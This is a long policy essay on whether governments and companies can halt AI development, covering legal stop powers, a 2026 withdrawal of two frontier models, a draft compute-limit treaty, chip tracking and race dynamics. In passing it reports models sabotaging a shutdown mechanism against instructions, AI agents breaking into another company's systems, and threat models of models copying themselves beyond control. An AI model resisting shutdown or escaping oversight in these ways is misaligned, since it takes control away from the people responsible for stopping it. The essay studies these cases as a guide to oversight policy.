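Fredric Jameson, an American Marxist critic, called Benjamin's brake an "odd idea". In a 2011 essay that Noys quotes, he complained that the left had adopted it as though capitalism "had the monopoly on change and futurity". Marx had wanted a technological future of his own. Jameson thought that if the left only tries to stop change, it leaves the future to its opponents.

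Left-accelerationists make a similar charge when they accuse others of "folk politics", which relies on what feels natural and, in their view, can't imagine or build a different society. They took the term from "folk psychology", the everyday beliefs about our own minds that some philosophers consider false.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants to halt AI. If governments stopped all frontier training tomorrow, the companies would still own the data centres, and nobody would have decided what AI should be for. When the halt ended, whoever resumed training first could decide that.

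Noys replies that the brake is meant to let people reorganize production for other purposes, not to freeze history at some favourite moment, such as Swedish social democracy, or return to life before capitalism. He also accuses the accelerationists of nostalgia, since they take their images of the future from Cold War space programmes and Chile's experiment with cybernetics. He argues that past and present struggles give the pause "a kind of content", making it more than "let's stop".

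The charge of nostalgia doesn't answer Jameson, even if it is fair, because both sides could be nostalgic and lack a plan. The reply about the clock is better. People can have an excellent reason to stop before they know where else to go, as the train driver on the Tay Bridge did.

But the driver could back up to the station and be finished, whereas during a thirty-year halt someone would have to keep deciding what remained forbidden, what research could continue and what would count as safe. The longer a halt lasts, the more of these decisions it requires, so Jameson's objection is weak against a six-month pause and strong against an open-ended halt. Noys's suggestion of defending past victories also gives little guidance on AI, because there are few to defend.

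Noys gives a reason to want negative capacity but little help in acquiring it, and he acknowledges the limits of his answer. In 2013 he left open whether interruption could cope with capitalism's ability to profit even from destruction. In 2020, when someone asked who would define and carry out a pause, he said that it would take "collectivities", and that he was therefore "not very hopeful".

### What a legal stop contains

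Lawyers have had to be more specific. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, studies how law halts dangerous things while they are running, from escalators to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. He argues that a stop button achieves little unless institutions have also settled several questions:

- What can people stop, how quickly, and could stopping do harm?
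- Who has the authority to order it?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts?
- Who is liable if the stop fails, comes too late or was unjustified?

Providing a stop button does not ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

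Stopping a system can be dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. A fire broke out in the locomotive that night, and firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, so the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. An AI agent halted mid-task may likewise leave behind scheduled jobs and instructions it has already sent, which somebody has to find and cancel.

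Authority usually involves a trade-off between speed and protection from mistakes. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an injunction. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, if there is no time to sue.

Courts sometimes grant an injunction even after the harm has begun. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court upheld one against an English newspaper, although others had already published the story abroad and online, because further publication would cause further distress. This is a partial answer to the objection that it is too late to restrict a technology once it has spread. The reasoning is weaker for an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, since a single remaining copy might be enough to cause one.

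The best example of a complete stop in Perez's collection is the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second of two crashes, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, Europe's regulator on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Nobody had yet established the cause. The American order had no end date and stayed in force until November 2020, when the regulator published a list of corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. So the regulators stopped the planes on preliminary evidence but demanded much better evidence to restart them. They also supplied the content that Jameson finds missing from the emergency brake, and they didn't need a vision of the future of aviation to do it, because they only had to specify what was wrong with one aeroplane.

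Liability affects whether people use a stop mechanism. People who expect blame for a needless stop will hesitate, while those who risk nothing may stop too readily. One British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018.

Perez examined forty AI laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could start again. He also analysed about 1,400 reported cases of harm from a public database and retained 1,213. In roughly 80 per cent of those, nobody stopped the system. The main thing missing was legal authority to stop it in cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and a technical means of doing so in cases involving vehicles, robots and agents.

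That division between legal and technical gaps is approximate. Perez had two language models classify each case independently, and they agreed only about 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible. But if the division is even roughly right, many harmful systems kept running because no law had made anyone responsible for stopping them, and legislators could change that.

### Withdrawal from the market

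The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a stop or on what evidence. His criticism applies less well to the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict access to such a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules make clear who has the authority, but the standard of evidence is vague, since the Commission may act where this is "necessary and appropriate".

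The United States had no such law when it forced a company to withdraw two AI models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter from the Commerce Department, received on 12 June 2026, that ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

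The technical part was easy, because the models ran on Anthropic's servers. Almost everything else was in dispute:

| | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Aviation law | Probably export-control law, but the government didn't publish the legal basis |
| Evidence | Two fatal crashes | A way around the safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow |
| Judges of the evidence | Aviation regulators | The government and the company, who disagreed |
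| Return to service | After corrections to every aircraft | In stages, after Anthropic trained a filter against the method |

Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. Export rules let the department impose a licence requirement by letter, as it had already done to block sales of advanced chips to China. But it is far from clear that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and the Defense Secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Amodei had asked for a power of this kind only days earlier, with protection against political favouritism.

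Both models were back by 1 July. The episode shows that a frontier model can be stopped, because one letter was enough to cut off users around the world from two of them in an evening. It is much weaker evidence that a government can change a trend, because the stop lasted less than three weeks and did not cover rival models, and the company obeyed.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by two members of the House, one from each party, would clarify who has the authority to halt frontier models (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down these models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). If officials have to wait for a catastrophe, though, they will act too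 late to prevent the disasters that people who want a halt fear most.

### Ending a technology already in use

Scholars of technology policy call the deliberate ending of a technology "discontinuation". Peter Stegmaier, Stefan Kuhlmann and others who study it complain that researchers and governments have paid far more attention to starting technologies than to ending them. These scholars treat ending a technology as a separate task with its own politics, because factories, jobs, habits and laws have grown up around the technology.

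The European Union phased out incandescent light bulbs under a 2009 rule, starting with the brightest and reaching the dimmest in 2012. Manufacturers had time to adjust and other kinds of bulb to sell. Many bans are only partial. The United States banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972, but a 2001 international treaty still allows countries to spray it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

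Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a better test of determinism, because many countries made them and each had a reason to continue while the others stopped. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production because the gases were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. CFC production has almost ended worldwide. Governments broke the trend by changing incentives that determinists tend to treat as fixed.

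Each of these technologies had a replacement that did roughly the same job for most purposes, but nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable AI. A halt would, however, let people keep the AI systems they already use. They would give up future benefits, whereas people who lose a technology they rely on have to change how they live or work. A halt on new models is therefore easier in one respect than a phase-out of old ones, which is a reason to refuse a dangerous technology before people depend on it.

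### Has AI outgrown the law?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI increasingly exceeds what any legal or political institution can restrain. He borrows the philosopher Hans Lindahl's term "a-legality" for something that law can't classify as either legal or illegal. A court can decide whether a company broke the law by copying books to train a model. But Veitch compares applying law to the trained model's own decisions with reading a criminal statute to a horse. He argues that these decisions escape legal categories because a model isn't a legal person and punishment can't motivate it.

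He gives several other reasons. Companies and software cross borders more easily than regulators do. Some AI agents run on blockchains (shared records kept by many computers at once), which can shield them from governments. States are building AI into their own work in ways that make it hard to remove. Democracies leave most economic power in private hands, so he doesn't expect voters to control AI companies either. Authoritarian governments rely on fear and loyalty, which software doesn't feel.

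The horse is a poor example for his purpose, because the law can control a horse without persuading it. Owners must mend fences and pay for damage, and officials can seize a dangerous animal. Perez points out that something similar is possible with AI. A model only produces output. An ordinary program turns that output into an action, such as sending an email, using passwords and accounts that somebody controls. That person can stop the action by cancelling the passwords, whatever the model writes.

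Veitch is right that instructing the software isn't enough. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's requests. These tests were artificial, and resistance was much rarer in more realistic ones, but the results are still a good reason to put the means of stopping a model outside the model itself.

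Veitch also considers the objection that legislators can change the law. He replies that restraining AI would mean giving up basic elements of law in a capitalist economy, including property. But regulators already order companies to destroy valuable property without overturning property law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the company Everalbum had trained a face-recognition model on its users' photographs without proper consent, and ordered it to delete both the data and the model. The order's weakness was practical, because the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that the model was gone.

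Laws are harder to enforce when the authorities can't find anyone in control. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If the agents had been running on stolen computers scattered around the world, there might have been no company to trace them to and no account to close. Veitch's thesis could well be true of such systems, but it isn't true of every system that acts by itself. In Perez's data, stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, the opposite of what one would expect from Veitch's thesis. But the systems Perez counts as autonomous include self-driving cars and patrol robots, which the police can physically locate.

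Veitch's best argument is that dependence makes AI harder to stop. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its public release, so few people could have come to rely on it. If a model had been running a country's benefit payments for five years, switching it off would harm people the same day, and a government might not dare. Veitch expects AI to become "too big to fail", as the banks were in 2008. If so, institutions that can stop AI now may gradually lose that ability without anyone repealing a law.

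### One system or a whole field

An institution that can stop one AI system may still be unable to stop AI development. Perez asks how anyone can stop a system that is already running. He separates this from the 2026 proposals to slow AI down, which were about how fast companies make models more capable.

A dispute over oil drilling shows why stopping a whole field is harder. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

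The regulators who grounded the 737 MAX had evidence about that design, and airlines could fly other planes in the meantime. A government that halted frontier AI would be in the Interior Department's position, because it would have to justify stopping models that had harmed nobody, including some that didn't exist yet, on the evidence of what other models had done. It would also need to track AI chips and deal with developers abroad, where its courts have little power.

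Refusals of single systems can still add up, as increasingly strict requirements for individual nuclear plants did in the United States. A regulator that kept refusing frontier models might similarly make them unprofitable to train, but only if it controlled access to most of the world's customers. The European Commission can't do this alone, because a company that withdraws a model from Europe can keep selling it elsewhere and use the revenue to train the next one.

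This approach also assumes that companies profit from a model only by selling it. A company that uses its best model for its own AI research benefits even if it never sells the model. A model can also do harm before it is sold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a power to withdraw products from the market would not have stopped them.

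## What would a halt require, and how long will it stay possible?

An AI model could do harm before anyone sells it, so governments would have to control training to prevent that harm. To halt AI development, they would have to control training in every country where someone could train such a model. No group of governments can do this today. They could build the capacity, but that may become impossible if they wait too long.

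*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a halt, with a commentary on each article. All four authors work at MIRI, which favours a halt. One of them, Peter Barnett, later wrote *The Closing Window*. The two works share an author and assumptions, so they are not independent evidence for each other.

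### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead a coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. Members would promise not to build artificial superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do, so the treaty limits compute instead:

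| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, with inspectors present and only approved methods |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

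An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore train small models without telling anyone, but an illegal run would be impractically slow.

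The ban starts at a low level of training compute. The 10,000-chip run in the earlier example used about 86 times that much, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already passed the limit with its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit where they expect no danger from 2025 methods, to leave a margin for better ones. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above it, and many were free to download. The treaty couldn't undo their release, so people could keep using them but could not train them much further.

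Each country would have 120 days to find and declare its larger clusters. Big data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Inspectors would watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that operators had described it honestly. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operators would have to switch them off.

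The coalition would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and halt production at any factory it couldn't monitor. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor the machines for making them.

Finally, the treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or lets people train a model across many sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and observe high-risk organisations from the inside. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so they think governments could monitor a large share of the technical staff.

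Each country could face up to 20 surprise inspections a year, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own soil. A veto would alarm the other power, which would also have spies and satellites, but without an inspection it would have to act on suspicion. The same veto applies to the limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten them immediately, but only for thirty days unless both powers agreed to an extension.

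### Why chips make this thinkable

Code and ideas are easy to copy, but advanced chips are extremely hard to make. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

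It would be hard to build a secret copy of this supply chain. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three Berkeley professors note that shipping one of ASML's machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German firm. Inspectors could count the world's new AI chips by visiting only a few companies.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, preventing the diversion of new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They judge that inspectors could handle the first two tasks even if dangerous training came to need much less compute, because an inspector can cut the power to a whole building and every new chip comes from a known factory. The search for hidden chips would fail first, because a small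 cluster can fit in an ordinary building. Their analysis leaves out law, politics and consumer hardware, all of which would make enforcement harder.

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to take a census of frontier AI chips from public sources. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Governments could do better, since they can demand sales records and question technicians. But even a census that missed only 1 per cent of the chips might not be enough, because that is about 200,000 chips, more than Barnett thinks a frontier model needs. The main reassurance is that, with present methods, anyone using the missing chips for one large training run would have to bring most of them together, and large data centres are easy to find.

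### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still set up such a regime later. On his definition they keep the option to restrain AI if, on coming to believe that its development posed unacceptable risks, major governments "would retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions". He describes fifteen ways in which they could lose the option, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo:

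| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including models that gain ability by running longer | Training spread over many sites; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one begins to operate by itself | | |
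| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refuse inspection; nobody is willing to punish violations |

Five of the fifteen are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse, and four are reversible, three of them political. A government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but nobody can withdraw a cheaper training method once researchers worldwide know it. In Carey's terms, the constraints on a halt are mostly soft now, and some are hardening.

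Barnett also marks which of these fifteen developments could cause others. One of the fifteen is someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. Eight of the others could lead directly to it, including lost chips, cheaper training and a breakdown in relations between the United States and China. The risks are therefore connected, and a government that dealt with fourteen of them could still lose the option to halt because of the remaining one.

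The ratings are one researcher's judgement and don't include odds or dates. Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise a point of no return before passing it. He concludes that governments should act early, but the same uncertainty means he can't rule out that the point has already passed.

Barnett's political group also fits his definition awkwardly. If the question is what governments could do once they were convinced of the danger, their refusal to admit inspectors is imperfect evidence, because it is partly a sign that they are not yet convinced. Whether willing governments could succeed is a separate question, and his technical groups are better evidence on it.

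### After someone has trained the model

Barnett's term "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

Stopping people from running such a model is much harder than stopping them from training it, as the draft treaty shows. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster that size has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the largest freely available models, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes. If a dangerous model of that size got out, people could run it on equipment that the treaty lets them keep. Preventing that would require a lower limit, and inspectors would have to search for clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

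Suppose instead that the company keeps the model to itself, becomes frightened and deletes it. A spy may already have taken a copy. Even if no copy remains, the company cannot prove this to a rival government, which would therefore have a reason to build its own model as a precaution.

The feasibility of a halt depends greatly on how far the weights have spread. The authorities may be able to prevent further copying if the developer has shared the weights with a few partners, but not if thousands of strangers have downloaded them. The worst case is a model that can find computers and copy itself onto them without help. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND that considered shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and he doubts that even these measures would be sure to work.

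This is a problem for anyone who wants to hold the power to halt in reserve. Governments would be most likely to stop training after a model did something terrifying, but by then stopping training would not be enough, because people could still run that model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore includes the ability to restrict running models among the capacities that authorities may need.

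A halt at that stage would still have some value. It would keep anyone from training an even more dangerous successor, and a model that exists only on one company's servers is much easier to contain than one anybody can download. "Far harder" does not mean impossible, and for a model that has not leaked, Barnett recommends monitoring its developer, which assumes that monitoring can still prevent harm.

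### How long would a compute threshold last?

Even a perfectly enforced compute threshold becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that this algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The following example is only an illustration. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 1,000 times the permitted compute, so 10²⁷ FLOP against a limit of 10²⁴. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it is 1,000 ÷ *r*ᵗ times the limit. The gap closes when *r*ᵗ = 1,000, which gives

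*t* = ln 1,000 ÷ ln *r*.

At 3 times a year this is about 6.3 years, and at 60 times a year it is about 1.7 years. After that, somebody could train the dangerous model without exceeding the limit.

The coalition could respond by lowering the limit, but it would then have to watch smaller clusters. To keep the same margin of safety, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink as fast as the compute requirement does:

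| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gap of 1,000 closes after | 16 chips must become one after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 17 years | 6.8 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 8 months |

Limits on research would lengthen these times by slowing progress. The table's rate of 1.5 is an invented case in which such limits slow progress a good deal but don't stop it. Choosing a stricter threshold at the start helps much less. A threshold ten times lower would widen the gap from 1,000 to 10,000, but that would add only about two years at a rate of 3, and seven months at a rate of 60. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research even though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

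Progress is also uneven from year to year. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size on the first day of the treaty would reduce the 6.3 years to about 4.5. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the threshold would no longer matter.

I would not put much weight on any single number. The range from 3 to 60 is wide, and the 1,000 is made up, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The rates also come from years when researchers could work freely and had more chips every year. A halt would end the largest experiments, which might slow progress even without a ban on research, but AI systems that do research might speed progress up.

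Enforcing the limits on research would probably be the hardest part of the treaty. A large training run uses as much electricity as a town, but developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede. They point out that governments have restricted ideas before. An American law of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided whether that law is compatible with free speech, so the question is still unsettled. In a gentler approach, an international centre in the 1990s paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

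### How long would there be to catch a cheat?

A pause can weaken even if algorithms don't improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models two rival countries that pause AI development at the same time, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. The leader has roughly that long to notice and respond.

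But both countries keep installing chips for permitted uses, and Gan assumes that their total compute doubles every six months. After two years of honest pausing, the follower is no closer to the leader in ability but has 16 times as much compute. A secret dash would now take less than six months, so the leader needs more and more monitoring to deter one. With Gan's assumed costs, monitoring stops being worth the expense after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth starting.

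These dates depend on an invented scenario, as Gan acknowledges, so they aren't forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for any plan that freezes training while letting chip factories run at full speed. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years.

The draft treaty addresses this by allowing its council to cap the number of AI chips made each year. The Berkeley professors would go further and build the pause into the hardware, as in the ten-year plan described earlier. They think how long the pause could last would depend partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They also warn that it might fail without a thorough census of existing chips.

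### Smuggled chips, open models and automated research

Sceptics who doubt that a halt is technically feasible can point to gaps in export controls, the nearest thing to a trial of chip tracking. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that smuggling through Southeast Asia continues and that Chinese users can remotely rent advanced American chips in the region's data centres. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports fears in late November 2026 that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached Beijing.

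Some of these leaks matter more than others. A rented chip sits in a commercial data centre that inspectors could visit, so renting gets round an export ban without necessarily getting round a halt. Smuggled chips are worse, because they have no accurate sales records. A country with enough of them could join a treaty, declare its other chips and keep a secret reserve.

The supply chain may also become less concentrated. China still lags in making chips, but it is spending heavily to become self-sufficient, and NDTV reports that it has avoided buying some chips that Washington was willing to sell. Barnett wants export controls on chip-making machines to keep the industry concentrated, but these controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own. An independent Chinese industry would badly damage a halt that the United States tried to impose by cutting China off, but it would do less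 harm to a halt that China had joined, since inspectors could visit Chinese factories too.

Open models are harder to control. In a letter of July 2026, reported in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), Amodei wrote that they are very difficult to safeguard or monitor. He also complained about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes far less compute than training from scratch, so he thinks it lets Chinese companies partly escape the limits on their chips. Amodei sells closed models that compete with theirs, so he has an interest in saying this, but the technical point is sound. Distillation also weakens compute thresholds, because a small run can give a model abilities that another developer needed a large run to produce. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would see the data for any run above 10²² FLOP and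 could refuse it, but they would miss smaller runs.

Using AI to do AI research could also make a halt harder to enforce. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing models already speed up work on their successors considerably. If so, progress will get faster as AI approaches dangerous capabilities, and a developer who cheats on a late pause will have less work left and better tools for doing it. Limits on research would also be harder to verify, because interviews with 5,000 engineers would reveal little if software were doing most of the work. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei takes the danger seriously enough to have asked Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use their latest models to train new ones.

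Some of the monitoring technology doesn't exist yet either. Scher and colleagues expect that chips that can securely report their own use are two to five years away, and a summary of Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* acknowledges doubts about some of the other methods. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that people can do the monitoring in the meantime. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with broad access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages and work logs. That seems feasible for known companies, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared laboratory.

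So the strength of the technical objection depends on how long the halt has to last and how many countries it has to cover. A government could pause its own companies for a few months by ordering them to use all their compute to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests. A pause of several years between rival countries would require tracked chips and inspectors. A halt lasting decades would also require governments to limit research, and I think the sceptics currently have the stronger argument there, because nobody has shown how to verify such limits.

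### Why MIRI would not wait

Many people who worry about AI would prefer to let development continue for longer and stop it closer to the point of danger. Barnett and Scher compared a halt with three other courses: an American government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. In their opinion, only the halt carried a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war alike. They also saw a medium risk that a halt would end in lasting authoritarian rule, and listed "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks.

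Scher and colleagues set out a few specific points on which MIRI's researchers disagree with other cautious people. Some would wait for warning signs, but Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that chips spread in the meantime. Others hope to pause briefly and have AI systems work out how to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues answer that the early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or too untrustworthy to be given it. They tell those who would rather build defences that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, are much cheaper than any protection against them.

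One can reject MIRI's view of the danger and still want governments to be able to halt AI development, but the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP depends on that view. Someone less worried would set it much higher, which would spare more of the industry. Inspectors would then only have to watch the very largest data centres, whereas a strict limit is hard to police from the first day. But a higher limit would also leave less time before algorithmic progress made training below it dangerous, at which point the limit would suddenly be useless.

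### Keeping the option open

Barnett doesn't ask governments to halt anything yet. He recommends that they find out where AI chips are, act against smuggling, and require that new chips work only if they securely report their location. He also wants them to discourage direct sales to many small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. He would allow exports of chip-making machines only to places likely to accept inspection later.

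He also wants public money for methods that can distinguish training from other uses and withstand attack by a state. He thinks companies should have to report their models' abilities, their accidents and their stocks of chips, perhaps to inspectors who work on site, as they do at American nuclear plants. He also thinks the United States and China should start telling each other where their main data centres are and what their systems can do.

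The Business Times reports that American lawmakers are negotiating whether to add three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to defence legislation due by the end of 2026. The bills include closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Amodei supports them as a way to stay ahead of China, whereas Barnett wants tracking so that both countries can eventually hold back AI development together. The same tracking device on each chip would serve either purpose. It would not track the millions of chips already in use, and each chip sold without it adds to the number that governments would have to find by other means.

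## Will companies and states stop when they can?

A government that knew where every AI chip was would still have to decide to act. Companies can already stop to some extent, because each can switch off its own training runs. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. They list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

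Such obstacles don't excuse anyone under Estlund's test of feasibility, because the companies could stop if they tried. But anyone planning a halt needs to know how strong the obstacles are, which depends largely on what each company or state expects its rivals to do.

### Two kinds of race

Game theorists have names for the two races described earlier, in which a pair of companies each choose whether to hold back or race. One is the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the first number is company A's points and the second is company B's:

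| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each company gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each, although they could have had 4.

The other is the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but each is tempted to run off after a hare:

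| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that racing alone now brings 3 points instead of 5, so a company races only if it doubts its rival.

Which table fits AI depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 points if the AI stays under control and nothing if it causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *x*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *x*) on average, which falls below 4 once *x* is more than one in five. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent will see a stag hunt. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why two people can agree about everything else and still disagree about whether a halt could hold.

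In January, Amodei predicted that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped, which is close to a prisoner's dilemma. The founders of Mechanize also assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which anyone who continues while the others stop would gain a great deal. MIRI's researchers think the winner of the race would probably die with everybody else, and that a government that understood this danger would therefore have little to gain by cheating.

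Andreessen thinks everyone is better off if everyone races. Neither table fits this view, because the top left cell would need a lower number than the bottom right. Someone who believes this has no reason to want an agreement to hold back, however well inspectors could enforce it.

Rivals may also disagree about what they stand to gain or lose by racing. If company A fears a catastrophe and company B doesn't, B will race whatever A does. A will race too if it knows this, so the outcome depends on the less worried company.

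The more companies there are, the more each must trust every rival to hold back. In the stag hunt above, a company holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose it has five rivals, and just one of them racing is enough to ruin the result. If it thinks each is 90 per cent likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the company races. It would hold back only if it thought each rival was more than about 92 per cent likely to do so.

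### What inspection changes

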